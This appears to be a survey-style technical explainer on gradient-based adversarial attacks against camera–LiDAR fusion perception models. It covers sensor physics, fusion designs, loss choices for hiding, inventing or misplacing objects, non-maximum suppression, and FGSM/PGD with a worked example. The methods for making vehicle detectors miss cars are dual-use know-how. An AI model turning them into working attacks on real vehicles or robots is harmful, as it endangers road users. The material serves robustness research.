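# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on perception models that fuse camera and depth data

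## Camera and depth sensing, sensor fusion and adversarial inputs

A gradient-based adversarial attack alters a neural network's input in small calculated steps until the network gives a wrong answer. Researchers first found adversarial inputs for networks that classify photographs. Many cars and robots combine data from a camera and a depth sensor. A fusion model uses data from two or more sensors to make a single prediction, such as a list of the vehicles on the road ahead with their positions and sizes. An attacker can alter the model's camera data, its depth data or both.

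Engineers combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, mainly to improve accuracy, since each sensor supplies information the other lacks. According to *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), cameras capture the fine visual detail that recognition needs, while LiDAR provides precise three-dimensional measurements. Many researchers also expect the combination to be harder to attack, because someone who fools the camera must still deal with the LiDAR. Whether that expectation holds depends on engineering details, starting with what each sensor measures.

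### What the sensors measure

A camera pixel collects light during the exposure and turns the total into a number. *VisionSIM* (Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of robot sensors, models the steps in between. Charge builds up until the pixel is full, noise adds to it, and a processor inside the camera reconstructs the colours, adjusts the tones and compresses the picture. The output is a grid of red, green and blue values with no distances. For example, a car 30 metres ahead and a half-size model of the same car at 15 metres fill the same pixels.

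A time-of-flight (ToF) sensor fills that gap by emitting its own light. A direct ToF sensor times a pulse's trip to a surface and back. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so the trip to the car and back takes 200 nanoseconds. *An Overview of Depth Cameras and Range Scanners Based on Time-of-Flight Technologies* (Horaud, Hansard and colleagues, 2020) notes that a precision of a few centimetres requires timing finer than one nanosecond.

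Direct ToF is also the most common principle in LiDAR, according to Guesmi and Shafique's *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on these sensors. A scanning LiDAR sweeps its pulses across the scene. Velodyne's widely used HDL-64E spins 64 lasers, each with its own detector, and returns over 1.3 million points a second from a full circle around the vehicle. Velodyne states an accuracy of 2 centimetres, but experiments that Horaud and colleagues cite found noise of 3.0 to 3.5 centimetres. Shifting a single point by 3 centimetres is therefore no larger than the sensor's ordinary error, which helps in judging what counts as a small change to LiDAR data. A flash LiDAR has no moving parts and lights the whole scene with one pulse, reading the returns on a grid of detectors.

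Indirect ToF replaces the pulse with continuous light whose brightness rises and falls in a regular wave. The sensor calculates distance from the phase lag between the emitted and returning waves. According to the survey *RGB Guided ToF Imaging System* (2024), such cameras usually take four samples per cycle, a quarter of a cycle apart. They work mostly indoors and over a few metres, so they suit robots better than cars. Because the wave repeats, a surface beyond a certain distance returns the same phase as a much closer one, and the sensor reports it as close.

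Stereo needs no light source of its own. Two cameras a fixed distance apart photograph the same scene, and the car appears at slightly different columns in the two images. This difference, called the disparity, equals the focal length times the distance between the cameras, divided by the depth. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, the car at 30 metres has a disparity of 16.7 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes its estimated depth by about two metres. Stereo depth is also less independent of the camera than LiDAR depth, because it is computed from the camera images and anything that alters them can alter the depth.

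All these sensors make errors even without an attacker. Jungerman and colleagues reproduce phantom LiDAR points in front of reflective objects, and returns so strong that the sensor measures a surface as closer than it is. A fusion model has to tolerate some disagreement between its sensors in normal operation, so disagreement alone is not enough to identify an attack.

### Three forms of depth data

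The simplest form is the depth map, an image whose pixels hold distances instead of colours. A network built for photographs can process it after minor changes, but such a network expects three colour channels and has learned from colour pictures. No depth collection of comparable size existed to train on. As Loghmani, Planamente and colleagues explain in *Recurrent Convolutional Fusion for RGB-D Object Recognition* (2018), researchers therefore recoloured depth maps so that they could reuse networks trained on photographs. ("RGB-D" is the usual shorthand for colour plus depth.)

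One way to recolour a depth map is to turn it into a surface-normal image. For each pixel, software computes the direction the surface faces and writes the three components of that direction into the red, green and blue channels. The flat rear of the car becomes one colour and the road another. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Robust RGB-D Object Recognition* (2015) compared four encodings and found that plain grey depth performed considerably worse than the three coloured ones. Surface normals did slightly better than a simple colour scale for distance, but that advantage vanished when the depth network was combined with a colour network.

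A point cloud is a set of measured 3D points, the usual output of a LiDAR. A depth map can be converted into a point cloud with simple geometry. A pixel at column *u* with depth *Z* lies (*u* − *c*) × *Z* / *f* to the side of the camera's axis, where *c* is the centre column and *f* is the focal length in pixels. The same formula with rows gives the height. If *f* is 1,000, a pixel 50 columns right of centre at a depth of 30 metres becomes a point 1.5 metres to the right. Increasing that pixel's depth value moves the point away along the camera's line of sight, so changing one number changes all three coordinates.

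The form of the depth data affects accuracy a good deal. In *Frustum PointNets for 3D Object Detection from RGB-D Data*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2017) gave several networks the correct image region for each car and had them predict a 3D box around it. An image network working on colour and depth patches succeeded for 18.3% of cars. A PointNet, a type of network that takes raw points, succeeded for 33.5%, and for 74.3% when another network first separated the car's points from the background. This is probably because neighbouring pixels in a depth map can represent points far apart in space, such as the edge of the car's roof and the building behind it. Many other detectors group the points into small cubes called voxels, or flatten them onto a top-down grid called the bird's-eye view (BEV).

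### Where the two kinds of data meet

Suppose again that a car stands 30 metres ahead and that camera and LiDAR both detect it. Early fusion combines their data at the input. Software projects the LiDAR points onto the camera image, so a pixel where a point lands on the car has three colour values and a distance. *A Light Perspective for 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes early fusion as passing the raw measurements together through a single network. The network mixes colour and distance from the first layer, so it never produces separate camera and LiDAR detections that could be compared.

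Feature-level fusion processes each sensor's data in its own network and joins the results at an intermediate layer. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) is a well-known example. Its LiDAR branch turns the LiDAR points into features and flattens them onto a top-down grid. Camera features have no depth, so the camera branch predicts, for every feature pixel, how likely each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres is. It then spreads the feature along the line of sight in those proportions and adds the results to the cells of the same grid. A car's camera and LiDAR features should then fall in the same cells. The model stacks the two grids, and further layers compensate for small misalignments before the final layers predict the bounding boxes. A poor depth prediction puts the car's camera features in the wrong place, even when the LiDAR has measured the car perfectly.

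A model can also fuse data at several intermediate layers. Loghmani and colleagues ran two identical image networks, one for colour and one for surface normals. They joined features from several layers of both networks and passed them in sequence to a recurrent network, which made the final classification.

In late fusion, each branch finishes processing its own data before the outputs are combined. The camera branch outputs a box around the car in the picture, the LiDAR branch outputs a box in 3D space, and a rule or a small network reconciles them. A typical rule projects the LiDAR box into the picture and accepts a match if the two boxes overlap enough. Late fusion also includes designs that join only the branches' final feature vectors, just before the classifier. *DecoratingFusion* (2025) describes late fusion as highly reliable because it can still operate when only one kind of data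 is available.

The reliability of fusion depends on what the rule does when the camera and depth branches disagree. If the rule requires both branches to report a car, an attacker can hide the car by fooling either one. If one report is enough, hiding the car takes two successful attacks, but inventing one takes only one attack. Neither version of this simple rule protects against both hiding and inventing cars.

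A cascaded pipeline runs the sensors' networks in sequence. In the Frustum PointNets of Qi and colleagues, an image detector first draws a 2D box around a car. The box, extended into space, marks out a wedge called a frustum, and the depth stage receives only the LiDAR points inside it. Those points determine the position and size of the final box, but "no 3D object will be detected given no 2D detection," as the paper puts it. Qi and colleagues were writing about dark scenes and hidden objects, but the remark also applies when an attacker suppresses the image detection. The LiDAR may return hundreds of points from the car, and no later stage will use them. As a remedy, the paper mentions proposing objects from the top-down view too.

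Papers use the stage names differently, so comparing results by label alone is misleading. *DecoratingFusion* classifies Frustum PointNets as late fusion. *PF3Det* (2025) uses "early fusion" for methods that run an image network first and attach its output to the LiDAR points before the LiDAR detector starts. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to include a model in which separate encoders feed a shared top-down grid. This is the BEVFusion design, which is feature-level fusion by the definition above. The safest way to compare models is by the layer where they combine the data.

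### Adversarial inputs and access to the model

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model make a mistake. Guesmi and Shafique trace the idea to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that changes too faint for a person to notice could make an image classifier fail. Later work also used visible changes, such as the adversarial patch, a bounded image region that an attacker optimises to mislead a model.

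The gradient makes the search for such inputs efficient. To train a network, engineers compute how its error changes with each of its weights. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes how the output changes with each number in the input. For the car ahead, this input gradient has one entry per colour value and one per depth value, and each entry gives the rate at which the model's confidence in the car changes as that value increases. A picture of 256 by 704 pixels, the size BEVFusion processes, holds about 540,000 colour values. Slight changes to all of them, each in the direction the gradient indicates, can together make the model miss the car, even though a slight change to any one has almost no effect. In a fusion model, the same calculation can cover the camera data and the depth data at once, as long as every operation between the inputs and the output has a usable derivative.

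In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights, and so can compute its gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of this information and must either observe how the model's outputs change with its inputs or develop the attack on another model and hope it transfers. Some papers add a grey-box case, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the structure but not the weights. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks largely concern cameras, while work on LiDAR and radar tends to assume white-box access. White-box experiments measure how fragile a model is when the attacker knows everything about it, so they are much weaker evidence of what an attacker without that access could do to a particular car.

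A second gap between experiments and real streets is the difference between digital and physical attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes digital attacks, which change pixel values, from physical ones, which change real-world signals such as road signs or lighting. The same distinction applies to depth data, since a researcher can either shift the points in a recorded scan or put an object in front of a real scanner. A digital attack can change the camera picture and the point cloud in any combination, including combinations that no real object could cause. A physical attack has to work through the sensors, so a single object determines both its colour in the picture and its shape in the scan, while distance and lighting change from frame to frame.

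### Datasets and average precision

Most experiments use recorded drives, usually from one of three datasets. KITTI, the oldest, pairs camera images with scans from a 64-beam Velodyne LiDAR. The Waymo Open Dataset contains camera and LiDAR recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo's vehicles. nuScenes has 40,157 annotated samples, each with one scan from a 32-beam LiDAR and six camera images that together cover 360 degrees.

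The usual score for a detector is average precision (AP). A detector gives each box it outputs a confidence value, and lowering the confidence threshold makes it find more real objects but also report more false ones. AP summarises the share of reported boxes that are correct across that range for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over classes. On KITTI, a box is correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 70% for cars, or 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. An attack that slightly shifts a car's predicted box can therefore lower AP as much as one that makes the detector miss the car, although the difference matters a great deal to a driver.

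Fusion improves detection on clean data. In Liu and colleagues' 2022 comparison on nuScenes, the best camera-only detector reached 45.1 mAP, the best LiDAR-only detector 60.3 and BEVFusion 70.2. These models differ in more than their sensors, so the gaps are only a rough measure of what each sensor adds. They do suggest that LiDAR contributes more than the camera to locating objects in space. Whether an attack on the camera alone would do limited harm still needs testing, because a network trained on both sensors may depend on the camera in ways that accuracy on clean data does not measure.

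### The belief that a second sensor protects

According to Guesmi and Shafique, fusion design rests on the assumption that at least one sensor will provide reliable information under most conditions. This assumption is easy to defend against an attacker because cameras and LiDAR rely on different physics. A poster of a pedestrian has the right colours, but LiDAR measures a flat sheet. The attacker must therefore either fool the LiDAR as well or hope that the model makes little use of its data.

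There are two reasons to doubt it. An attacker deliberately targets a system's weak point, unlike rain, darkness or hardware faults. A reliable sensor is also useless if the model gives its data too little weight, and the cascaded pipeline shows how completely a design can discard good data. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, accounts for this weighting when it traces each attack from the sensor to the vehicle's motion. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge" and is also the title of Khan and colleagues' review.) Many of the paths depend on a condition such as "LiDAR dominates sensor fusion". If the condition fails, the fusion step suppresses the error and stops the attack.

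Few researchers have run the experiments that could settle the matter. Khan and colleagues classified 48 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and 2025, of attacks on road vehicles' perception systems. Seventeen cover attacks on cameras, seventeen on LiDAR, seven on radar and seven on fusion systems. Three of the seven fusion attacks use a single sensor and four use several. Two of the seven target satellite positioning, which leaves five on the sensors that detect objects.

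In the same review, 16 of the 48 studies propose fusion as a defence. Khan and colleagues object that these papers offer no evidence that the recommended fusion would withstand the attack in question, and they call the belief that fusion is inherently secure a "false assumption". They attribute the shortage of tests mainly to how complex the experiments are. An attack on several sensors has to be synchronised, the equipment is expensive, and academics rarely get access to the fusion software of commercial vehicles.

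"False" is too strong, because a count of seven studies out of 48 shows only that the field has neglected the question, not how the missing experiments would have turned out. The sample is also narrow because Khan and colleagues left out robots other than road vehicles. Their 48 studies therefore don't include attacks on the colour-and-depth models that indoor robots use to recognise objects.

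## Attack objectives and perturbation limits

Anyone testing a fusion model against an attacker must first decide what the attacker wants and how much of the input the attacker may change. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, put both into one optimisation problem for a model with *n* sensors:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x*₁ + *m*₁ · *δ*₁, …, *x*ₙ + *m*ₙ · *δ*ₙ), *y*)

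subject to ‖*δ*ᵢ‖ ≤ *ε*ᵢ for each attacked sensor, and *δ*ᵢ = 0 for each of the others.

Here *f* is the trained model with its weights fixed, and *x*ᵢ is the clean data from sensor *i*. For the car 30 metres ahead, *x*₁ could be the camera picture and *x*₂ the LiDAR scan. The attacker adds the perturbation *δ*ᵢ to *x*ᵢ, with one number for each value. The mask *m*ᵢ marks which values the attacker may change, and the budget *ε*ᵢ limits the size of the change. The correct answer is *y*, for instance the true box around the car. The loss *L* grows as the model's output moves away from *y*.

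In a single-input attack on the camera, *δ*₂ is zero, but the model still receives the clean LiDAR scan, so the gradient points to colour changes that raise the loss despite the LiDAR data. A joint attack varies both *δ*₁ and *δ*₂, so the search includes combinations in which each change makes the other more effective.

### Norms, masks and budgets

The bars in ‖*δ*ᵢ‖ stand for a norm, which expresses the size of the whole perturbation as one number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three usual choices. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. If an attacker brightens 100 pixels of a grey picture by 2 levels each, the L0 norm is 100, the L2 norm is 20 and the L∞ norm is 2. Wang and colleagues mostly use L∞, which allows a slight change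 to every value at once.

The perturbation is multiplied by a mask of ones and zeros, which cancels it wherever the mask is zero. A mask of all ones lets the attacker change the entire picture or scan. Wang and colleagues also test masks that limit the perturbation to the boxes around cars, to approximate physical attacks, since a person can alter a car but not the sky behind it. The approximation is rough because the attacker still sets every pixel inside the box separately.

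For an adversarial patch, the attacker normally replaces the picture inside a mask. In *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) write the patched picture as (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *δ*, where *m* is the mask, *x* is the original picture and *δ* is the patch. The change to each pixel can be large, but the patch covers only a small area. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023), a paper on camera-only attacks against fusion models, adds a mask loss to the attack loss so that the gradient adjusts the location of the perturbation as well as its colours.

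Each sensor needs its own perturbation limit in its own units. Wang and colleagues limit colour changes in intensity levels and LiDAR changes in metres. They move the measured points, which changes the depth map calculated from them. When they trained models on attacked data, the limits were 2 levels and 0.3 metres. Two levels are less than 1% of the usual colour scale of 0 to 255, a change too small to see. The LiDAR limit is roughly ten times the noise measured on the HDL-64E scanner. If this limit applies to each coordinate separately, as the L∞ norm implies, a point can move up to 0.52 metres diagonally.

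There is no equivalence between pixel levels and metres. Expressing both as a share of the sensor's range doesn't help, because 2/255 of a 60-metre range is 47 centimetres, enough to scramble the shape of a car's rear. So when an experiment finds that a model withstands LiDAR attacks better than camera attacks, the finding applies to the pair of budgets tested and could reverse with another pair.

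A more principled choice is to tie the budget to the sensor's noise. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping*, do this for robots that choose where to grip an object from colour and depth images. Their purpose is protective, since the adversarial pattern steers the robot's gripper away from human hands, but the optimisation is the same. Colour and depth share one mask and one loss. The colour budget *ε* is 8/255 everywhere, while the depth budget grows with the measured depth *d*:

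*ε*(*d*) = *ε* × (1 + *λ* × (*d* − *d*min) / (*d*max − *d*min))

With *λ* = 1, the farthest pixel may change twice as much as the nearest. Compared with a constant depth budget, this distance-dependent budget made the pattern more effective on two grasping networks and less effective on a third, so there is little evidence yet that it strengthens an attack. Its advantage is that it has some physical meaning.

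### Losses for different goals

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attacks that make objects vanish from those that fabricate objects and those that change an object's label. A detector's training loss usually combines terms for the class, the presence of an object and the position of the box. An attacker can maximise the whole sum, but this doesn't control which kind of error results. To cause a specific error, the attacker chooses or builds a loss for it. The general formula maximises a loss, but many papers minimise its negative, which is equivalent.

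The simplest specific error is a wrong label. A classifier gives each class a score, and Zheng and colleagues minimise the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If a mug scores 0.7 as a mug and 0.2 as a bowl, the margin is 0.5, and the classifier mislabels the mug once the margin falls below zero. Each gradient step lowers the mug score and raises the bowl score. If the vase score overtakes the bowl score, later steps raise the vase score instead. An attacker who wants a particular label subtracts that label's score rather than the highest other score.

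Small differences between losses can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on images of handwritten digits, with a randomly chosen wrong digit as the target. A margin calculated from probabilities succeeded in 44% to 74% of trials, depending on how they kept the pixel values valid. The same margin calculated from the logits, the raw scores before the network turns them into probabilities, always succeeded. When a network gives one class a probability close to 1, its probabilities barely change around the clean image, so the gradient there is tiny. For one loss, the gradient averaged about one millionth at the clean image and one half at the adversarial one. An attack can therefore fail because the loss was badly chosen, even if the model is not robust.

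To hide a car, the attacker lowers the detector's confidence in it. Many image detectors output an objectness score, the confidence that a box contains any object. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes minimising the highest objectness score as a widely used choice. The gradient of this loss acts only on the highest-scoring box at each step, while minimising the sum over boxes lowers all the scores together. Some newer losses also include the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, but the box with the most overlap can already have a low score, and lowering that score further achieves little.

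The score that a hiding attack suppresses depends on how the detector is built. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) hides a traffic cone from two camera–LiDAR detectors. BEVFusion produces a heatmap, a top-down grid of confidence values for each class, and the attack lowers the traffic-cone values around the cone's true position. For DeepInteraction, the attack lowers the score of the proposal that corresponds to the cone. Neither loss specifies what the detector should output instead, so the attack succeeds with any output that omits the cone.

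A loss for creating a false object has the opposite sign from a loss for hiding a real one. The attacker chooses an empty place, such as a clear stretch of road, and raises the model's score for a car there.

The box-regression loss measures the error in a box's position and size, for example as the sum of squared differences between predicted and true coordinates. Maximising it pushes the edges of the box away from the car, although the detector may still report a car with high confidence. Wang and colleagues chose this loss for their attacks because they found it highly effective. On KITTI, a small shift is enough to lower average precision. An otherwise perfect 3D box 4 metres long fails the 70% overlap test if it is more than 0.71 metres too far forward.

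In practice, an object's class and position are hard to attack separately. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, attacked an image detector with the classification loss and the localization loss in turn, and found that either one damaged both classification and box accuracy. The two tasks share most of the network, so a perturbation that corrupts the shared features harms both. However, the gradients of the two losses agreed only partly in direction, so adding the losses can cause one to partly cancel the other's effect.

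The last loss changes estimated depth. In *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) attacked networks that predict a depth map from a single picture. Their targeted attack compares the prediction with a false depth map, *C* · *M* + *y* · (1 − *M*), where *M* marks the car's pixels, *y* is the true depth map and *C* is a depth the attacker chooses. With *C* = 100 metres, the gradient pushes the car's predicted depth towards 100 metres and keeps the rest of the scene near its true depth. The attack could change a car's predicted depth from 20 metres to 80. Zhang and colleagues did not test fusion models, but a similar error could arise in BEVFusion's camera branch, which also relies on predicted depth.

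### Many candidate boxes for one object

An attacker has to change only one decision per picture to fool a classifier, but a detector makes a separate decision for every candidate box. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, point out that the number of possible boxes grows with the square of the number of pixels. The 256-by-704 pictures that BEVFusion processes have billions of possible boxes. Detectors score only a small selection of boxes, which depends on the picture. Xie and colleagues found that a perturbed picture could produce new candidates, which the network might still classify correctly even though the attack had fooled all the old ones.

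Several candidate boxes usually cover the same car, each slightly offset from the others. To avoid reporting the car several times, most detectors use non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes. If three boxes around the car score 0.92, 0.90 and 0.85, only the first appears in the output. If an attacker lowers that box's score to 0.3, the second box survives and the detector still reports the car with a score of 0.90.

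Xie and colleagues' method, Dense Adversary Generation, attacks all the candidate boxes together. For each candidate, it subtracts the score of a randomly assigned wrong class from the score of the correct class, then minimises the sum of these differences. Once the network misclassifies a candidate, the method drops it from the sum. To get enough candidates, Xie and colleagues raised the NMS overlap threshold in the proposal stage from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the number of candidates per image from about 300 to about 3,000. Most possible boxes then lie within a few pixels of a candidate that the attack covers.

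In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked the camera input of AVOD, a detector that combines camera images with LiDAR data. They assumed that the attacker could not alter any part of the model, including non-maximum suppression (NMS). Their attack greedily lowers the score of the highest-scoring box left after NMS until either the car disappears or NMS removes that box and another takes its place. The new top box becomes the next target, and the process continues until no boxes remain. Applied to a whole image, this removes every object. To hide one car, the attacker restricts the attack with a mask and lowers the scores of the top *k* boxes together.

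The assumption is stricter than white-box access requires, because an attacker with a copy of the model could read the deleted boxes from that copy without interfering with the victim's model. The greedy method is still convenient because it doesn't need a list of hidden candidates.

Inventing an object in AVOD is harder than hiding one because the model works in two stages. A region proposal network first selects places that may contain an object, and a second network classifies them. To hide objects, Park and colleagues attacked only the second stage, which took less distortion. To invent one, they also had to attack the first stage, because the second scores only the regions that the first proposes, and without a score the gradient has nothing to raise. They therefore combined the losses of both stages and gave the proposal loss much more weight. They also required LiDAR points inside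 the false box, since a detector can easily discard candidates without any. The L2 distortion per pixel was over 1.3, compared with a median of about 0.28 for hiding objects.

Some newer detectors, such as detection transformers, do not need NMS because they learn to output one box per object. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) explain in *Corrupting Attention* that these transformers also lack a dense map of objectness scores, so losses designed for older detectors work less well on them. Their loss instead targets attention, the mechanism that the transformers use to compare all parts of an image. It pushes the attention values at the objects' positions towards a scrambled pattern, which makes the boxes fail. With colour changes of at most 8/255, the attack cut one transformer's mAP from 42.1 to 0.97, about a quarter of the mAP left by the best earlier attack. The model uses only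 a camera, but the result also matters for testing fusion models, because an old loss could make a new detector look safer than it is.

### Hard budgets and distortion penalties

The general formula sets a hard budget. Any perturbation within the limit is acceptable, and the attacker looks for the one that does the most damage. The alternative is to look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Carlini and Wagner do this by minimising

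‖*δ*‖ + *c* × *g*(*x* + *δ*)

where *g* falls to zero or below once the attack succeeds, and *c* sets how much success counts against distortion. If *c* is too small, the perturbation stays near zero and the attack fails. If it is too large, the attack succeeds with more distortion than necessary. In their tests on digits, attacks rarely worked with *c* below 0.1 and always worked above 1, but became less efficient there.

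They find *c* by binary search. If the attack succeeds with a trial value, the next round uses a smaller *c*, and if it fails, a larger one. After 20 rounds they have approximately the smallest value that works. In 70% of cases, the distortion was within 5% of the best they could find with any *c*. The search is slow because each round is a complete attack. Park and colleagues also use binary search but apply the weight to the distortion, so in their formula a larger weight means a fainter perturbation.

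LiDAR attacks restrict changes to the scan with either a hard limit or a penalty in the loss, and the two permit different changes. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for testing LiDAR models, limits how far each point may move. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds the sum of squared displacements to the loss. A thousand points that each move 3 centimetres add 0.9 square metres to this sum, and so does a single point that moves 95 centimetres. The penalty is therefore the same for ordinary noise as for a stray point in mid-air, which a hard limit per point rules out.

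*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, notes that studies with a hard perturbation budget report the attack success rate at that budget, while studies that look for the smallest successful perturbation report its mean or median size. The median is the budget at which half the attacks succeed. Neither number can be calculated from the other, so *AttackBench* measures success across a range of budgets.

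If a joint attack uses a penalty to restrain its perturbations, it must add colour distortion and point displacement, which have different units. The sum needs a weight that sets how many intensity levels equal a metre, and the attack will favour whichever sensor's perturbations are penalized less under that weight. Hard limits keep the two quantities separate, but a full evaluation then needs success rates over a grid of colour and distance limits.

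### Averages over scenes and transformations

A perturbation optimised for one recorded scene may fail in the next. The usual remedy is to optimise the average loss over many cases:

maximise E[*L*(*f*(*T*(*x*, *δ*)), *y*)]

Here *T* inserts the same perturbation *δ* into a scene *x* under randomly chosen conditions, and E is the average over scenes and conditions. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so changes to *δ* that help the attack in one scene and hurt it in another tend to cancel, while changes that help in most scenes accumulate. Optimizing the average over scenes produces a universal perturbation. For a patch, the average also covers its position, rotation and scale, which is called expectation over transformation. A universal perturbation usually harms the model's prediction on a given image less than a perturbation made for that image, as Zhang and colleagues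 observe for depth estimation.

Zheng and colleagues give an objective averaged over pictures and transformations, but in their experiments they optimise a separate patch for each picture and leave out the transformations. They describe this as the worst case for the defender. It is a sensible way to test a defence, but it probably overstates how well a single printed patch would work, which matters when comparing patch studies.

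With fusion models, each transformation has to be consistent across sensors. Rotating a car in the image without rotating its LiDAR points would produce a mismatch that no real scene contains. Park and colleagues considered it too difficult to transform both correctly, so they averaged over different KITTI vehicles instead, resizing their universal patch to fit each one. Because AVOD could process only one scene at a time, they adjusted the same patch on one scene after another and went through the whole set 25 times. This only approximates the average, because adjusting the patch for one car can partly undo the adjustment for the previous car.

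Cui and colleagues avoid the contradiction by calculating both sensors' data from a single 3D model of a traffic cone. They average over different placements of the cone in recorded nuScenes drives, and use separate placements for optimising, selecting and testing the attack. They limit the colour of each small surface element and the distance it may move inwards or outwards, and use masks to leave parts of the cone unchanged. They use gradients to determine the colours but choose the shape from predefined candidates, because calculating the sensor data and detecting the cone both involve discrete operations.

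## Iterative adjustment of camera and depth inputs

After choosing a loss and a budget for each sensor, an attacker still has to find a perturbation that works. A camera image can hold half a million colour values, which makes random guessing ineffective, so the attacker computes the gradient, changes the inputs slightly and repeats. This is routine for a single image, but attacking a camera and a depth sensor together takes a few extra decisions, and a poor decision can make a vulnerable model appear robust.

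### The one-step sign method

The simplest gradient attack takes one step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*)

Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function reduces each of its entries to +1 or −1, or to 0 if the entry is zero. Every value with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full *ε* in the direction that raises the loss, however small its gradient. This suits an L∞ limit, which applies to each value separately, so changing one pixel less does not allow a larger change to another.

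If the loss were a linear function of the input, no perturbation within the budget could increase it more than a single step of the fast gradient sign method. The method assumes that neural networks behave linearly enough for this step to work in practice. One image classifier mislabelled 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The loss of a real model is curved, so the gradient at the clean input gives the slope only at that point. Carlini and Wagner note that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation, and that taking several smaller steps produces better results. Speed still matters in adversarial training, which generates new attacks throughout training. Wang and colleagues trained their fusion models on attacks made with a single sign step from a random start, and tested them with the slower iterative method.

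### Projected gradient descent with two inputs

That iterative method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update as

*x* ← Π(*x* + *α* · sign(∇*L*))

where *α* is a step size, usually smaller than the budget, and Π is a projection that returns the input to the budget if the step has left it. ("Descent" refers to the equivalent task of minimising the negative loss.) For a model with a camera and a depth sensor, the procedure runs as follows:

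1. Start from the clean picture and clean depth data, or from a random point within both budgets.
2. Run the model on the current picture and depth data together, and compute the loss. This is the forward pass.
3. Work backwards from the loss to the inputs. Where the camera and depth branches meet, the calculation continues down both, so one backward pass yields a camera gradient *g*₁ and a depth gradient *g*₂.
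4. Add *α*₁ · sign(*g*₁) to the picture and *α*₂ · sign(*g*₂) to the depth data.
5. Project each perturbation onto its own budget.
6. Clip any value that the sensor could not produce, such as a colour above 255 or a negative distance.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the attack succeeds or the steps run out, and keep the best result found along the way.

A single-input attack simply leaves out the update for the other sensor.

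The projection depends on the norm. Under an L∞ limit of 2 intensity levels, it reduces a 3-level change in a colour value to 2 levels. If the limit is on the straight-line distance each LiDAR point may move, such as 0.3 metres, and a point has moved 0.4 metres, the projection multiplies its displacement by 0.75 and keeps the direction. Clipping to valid values cannot break an L∞ limit, because the clean value is already valid and clipping only moves the altered value closer to it.

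When the attacker moves LiDAR points but the network reads a depth map, step 2 must also recompute the map from the moved points in every round, as Wang and colleagues did during both attacks and adversarial training. The gradient must then pass back through this conversion, which is a separate problem.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a detector gives a car the score

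*s* = 3*c* + 0.4*d* − *cd*

where *c* is the brightness of the car in the picture and *d* is its measured depth in metres. The product *cd* stands in for fusion, since it makes the effect of each sensor depend on the other. At first *c* = 0.6 and *d* = 2, so *s* = 1.4. The detector misses the car if the score falls below 1.36. The attacker may change the brightness by up to 0.03 and the depth by up to 0.10 metres, in steps of 0.01 and 0.05 metres.

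The gradient of the score is 3 − *d* with respect to brightness *c* and 0.4 − *c* with respect to depth *d*, which gives 1 and −0.2 at the start. The attacker therefore lowers the score by darkening the car and increasing its depth. The first joint step gives *c* = 0.59, *d* = 2.05 and a score of 1.3805, and the second gives *c* = 0.58, *d* = 2.10 and a score of 1.362. The third step would take the depth to 2.15, but the projection holds it at 2.10 while the brightness falls to 0.57. This lowers the score to 1.353, and the detector misses the car.

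The table compares this attack with four others after three steps.

| Attack | Brightness | Depth (m) | Score after three steps | Steps needed to hide the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, steps of 0.01 and 0.05 m | 0.57 | 2.10 | 1.353 | 3 |
| Camera alone | 0.57 | 2.00 | 1.370 | Never succeeds |
| Depth alone | 0.60 | 2.10 | 1.380 | Never succeeds |
| Joint, sign step of 0.01 for both | 0.57 | 2.03 | 1.3649 | 6 |
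| Joint, 0.01 times the raw gradient | 0.570 | 2.006 | 1.3691 | 35 |

To succeed, the attack must lower the score by slightly more than 0.04. Within the budgets, changing only the camera input can lower it by 0.03, and changing only the depth input can lower it by 0.02. Changing both lowers it by 0.047 rather than 0.05, because the product term reduces the combined effect by 0.003. A model can therefore withstand every single-input attack at a given pair of budgets and still fail against a joint attack at the same budgets.

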